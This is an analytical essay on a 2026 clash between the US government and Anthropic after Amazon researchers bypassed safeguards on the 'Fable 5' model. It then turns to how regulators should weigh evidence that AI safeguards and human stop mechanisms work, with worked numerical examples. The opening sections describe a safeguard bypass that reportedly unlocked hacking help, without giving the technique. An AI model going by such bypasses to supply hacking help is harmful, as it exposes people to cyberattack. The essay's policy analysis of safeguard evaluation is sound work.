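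Amazon researchers found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the Treasury Secretary on 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. In his letter, he cited export-control laws and threatened penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not bar only foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

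The White House and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order. White House adviser David Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). An Anthropic source said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

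Officials and Anthropic also disagree about the evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), a Wired article, adds that the National Security Agency reviewed the matter and believed Fable 5's safeguards could be removed. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It said that perfect resistance to such bypasses is probably impossible at present, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

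Anthropic replied that the safeguards still worked against most misuse. It also argued that this particular failure added little risk, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it published the conclusion and named the models. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Officials may have had secret evidence, but on the public record Anthropic's account of the bypass is better supported.

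In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Members of Congress objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

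On 26 June, Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place and allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. This was conditional credit, though the department set no fixed date for new evidence.

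Anthropic had also trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. In the model above, the 99% figure is the classifier's effectiveness against that one technique. If the technique accounted for a fifth of the misuse risk, blocking it would remove at most about 20% of the total.

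The classifier may not have been the deciding factor. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the company's new commitments may have mattered more. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes persuaded officials.

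The restoration was gradual and, as Perez notes, depended on evidence. This was a strength of the process, but Anthropic could not know in advance what it had to prove. The order may also have given AI companies a reason to hide flaws, and Ben Murphy, a policy researcher quoted by Nolan, warned that it could discourage them from being open with the government. A rule that gave some credit for promptly reporting a bypass would reduce that danger.

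### Burden of proof

A company that wants credit for a safeguard should have to prove that it works. The company controls the servers, logs and staff, so it can gather the evidence more easily than a regulator can. If the evidence is missing, the regulator should give no credit.

The regulator should bear some burden when it wants to stop a system that people already use lawfully. The loss of Fable 5 affected British hospitals, companies and researchers, according to a British member of parliament quoted by Nolan. A simple rule is to pause a system if

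*p* × *H* > *S*,

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm that the pause would prevent if it is, and *S* is the harm the pause would cause.

Suppose a two-day pause would cost customers £2 million. If the danger would cause £10 million of permanent losses, the pause is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 20%. If the permanent losses would be £2 billion, the threshold falls to 0.1%. But if banks could later recover 90% of the £10 million, the pause would prevent only £1 million of lasting harm and would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. Officials therefore need less proof of danger when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse.

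The company's burden should rise for the same reasons. Suppose a regulator will accept an expected loss of £10,000 each time staff need to use a stop mechanism. If a failed stop would cost £100,000, the mechanism can be allowed to fail up to 10% of the time, and 29 independent trials without a failure would support that. If a failed stop would cost £10 million, the limit is 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For larger or irreversible harms, testing alone becomes impractical, and the company should have to remove the dangerous permission or use a guard simple enough for engineers to understand fully.

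Officials could abuse the rule for pauses by claiming a harm large enough to justify stopping almost anything, so they should have to give evidence for both the harm and its probability. *The Once and Future Fable #3*, a commentary that rejects the government's case against Fable 5, still argues that the White House needs the power to take such a model offline. It proposes giving officials some deference when they assert an emergency, then examining their claims. A law could do this by letting an emergency order take effect at once but expire within days unless officials showed their evidence to the company or, if it was secret, to a court.

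Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for bypasses. The scale could help set the burden in such cases by scoring how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. These scores are useful, but none of them measures whether victims could undo the harm. The companies drafting the scale would also benefit from low scores, so a regulator should check its thresholds before adopting it.

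### Small providers

Strict evidence requirements are harder on small companies because the cost of a test depends little on the number of customers. A €30,000 test costs €10,000 per customer for a supplier with three customers, but €10 per customer for one with 3,000. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), published by ACT, a trade group whose members include small developers, reports these developers' concern that the AI Act's high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. It also says the 2026 amendments address several of their concerns.

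Article 99 already limits fines for small companies. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can owe up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore owe at most €60,000. The EDPB's guidance has a similar effect. In its example of a dating app with a turnover of €500,000 that sold sensitive data, the starting amount falls from at least €4 million to at least €10,000.

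Smaller fines protect small companies from ruin, but they make a penalty discount worth less. For these companies, conditions they must meet before selling a system may be a stronger incentive.

A regulator can make proof cheaper for small companies, but it shouldn't accept weaker proof just because a company is small. A two-person company's payment agent can empty a customer's bank account just as a large company's can. If fifty small suppliers use the same component to cancel bank keys, one independent laboratory could test it for all of them. Each supplier would then only have to show that it had installed the component correctly and that its customers' staff used it. A regulator could also provide a shared test environment and ask for fewer trials where the possible harm is small.

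### A worked assessment

Suppose a benefits office uses AI software that refuses 10,000 claims a year. An auditor rechecks a random sample and estimates that the software, before any human review, wrongly refuses 1,000 of them. The supplier claims that staff can stop any wrongful refusal and that the cancel function works 99% of the time.

The auditor first checks which refusals the safeguard covers. Most refusals wait 48 hours, during which a reviewer can cancel them, but refusals of emergency payments take effect immediately. About 100 of the 1,000 wrong refusals are of emergency payments, so the supplier is wrong to say "any". The regulator judges that a wrongly refused emergency payment does five times as much harm as another wrong refusal, because the claimant may go without food. The total harm is then 900 + 100 × 5 = 1,400 units, and the safeguard covers 900 of them, or 64%.

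Next the auditor plants 200 wrong refusals among the reviewers' ordinary cases, and the reviewers cancel 120 of them in time. Finally, the auditor tests the cancel function 300 times, including on letters already in the print queue, and it works every time. The table uses the lower 95% confidence bound for both results.

| Term | Evidence | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Wrong refusals that wait for review, weighted by harm | 64% |
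| Timely use | 120 of 200 planted errors cancelled in time | 54% |
| Effectiveness | 300 of 300 cancellations worked | 99% |
| Risk removed | The three values multiplied | 34% |

The supplier's 99% figure was accurate for the cancel function, but the regulator should credit the safeguard with removing about a third of the risk. That estimate depends on how harmful it is judged to be to wrongly refuse an emergency payment. If the harm were ten times as great instead of five, the estimate would fall to about 25%.

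The regulator leaves the system in the high-risk class and gives no credit for emergency claims. It requires the office to pay those claims provisionally until a person has reviewed them. Because the cancel function did well, the regulator lets the office test it yearly instead of quarterly. It does not reduce the checks on reviewers, who missed 40% of the planted errors.

The office makes the change to emergency payments, which raises coverage to 100%. It also halves each reviewer's caseload. In a new test the reviewers cancel 170 of 200 planted errors, which supports a value of at least 80% for timely use. The safeguard now removes about 79% of the risk, and the remaining harm falls from about 920 units to about 290. The office will also lose some money in provisional payments to fraudulent claimants, so the regulator asks it to report that loss.

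The regulator accepts the new figure for six months. The credit lapses earlier if the supplier changes the model or the reviewers' caseload rises by more than 10%. If the office later faces a fine over a wrongful refusal, its test results and staffing records will be evidence of the measures it had implemented. They could also count against it, for instance if they showed that managers had doubled the caseload again and stopped planting errors.
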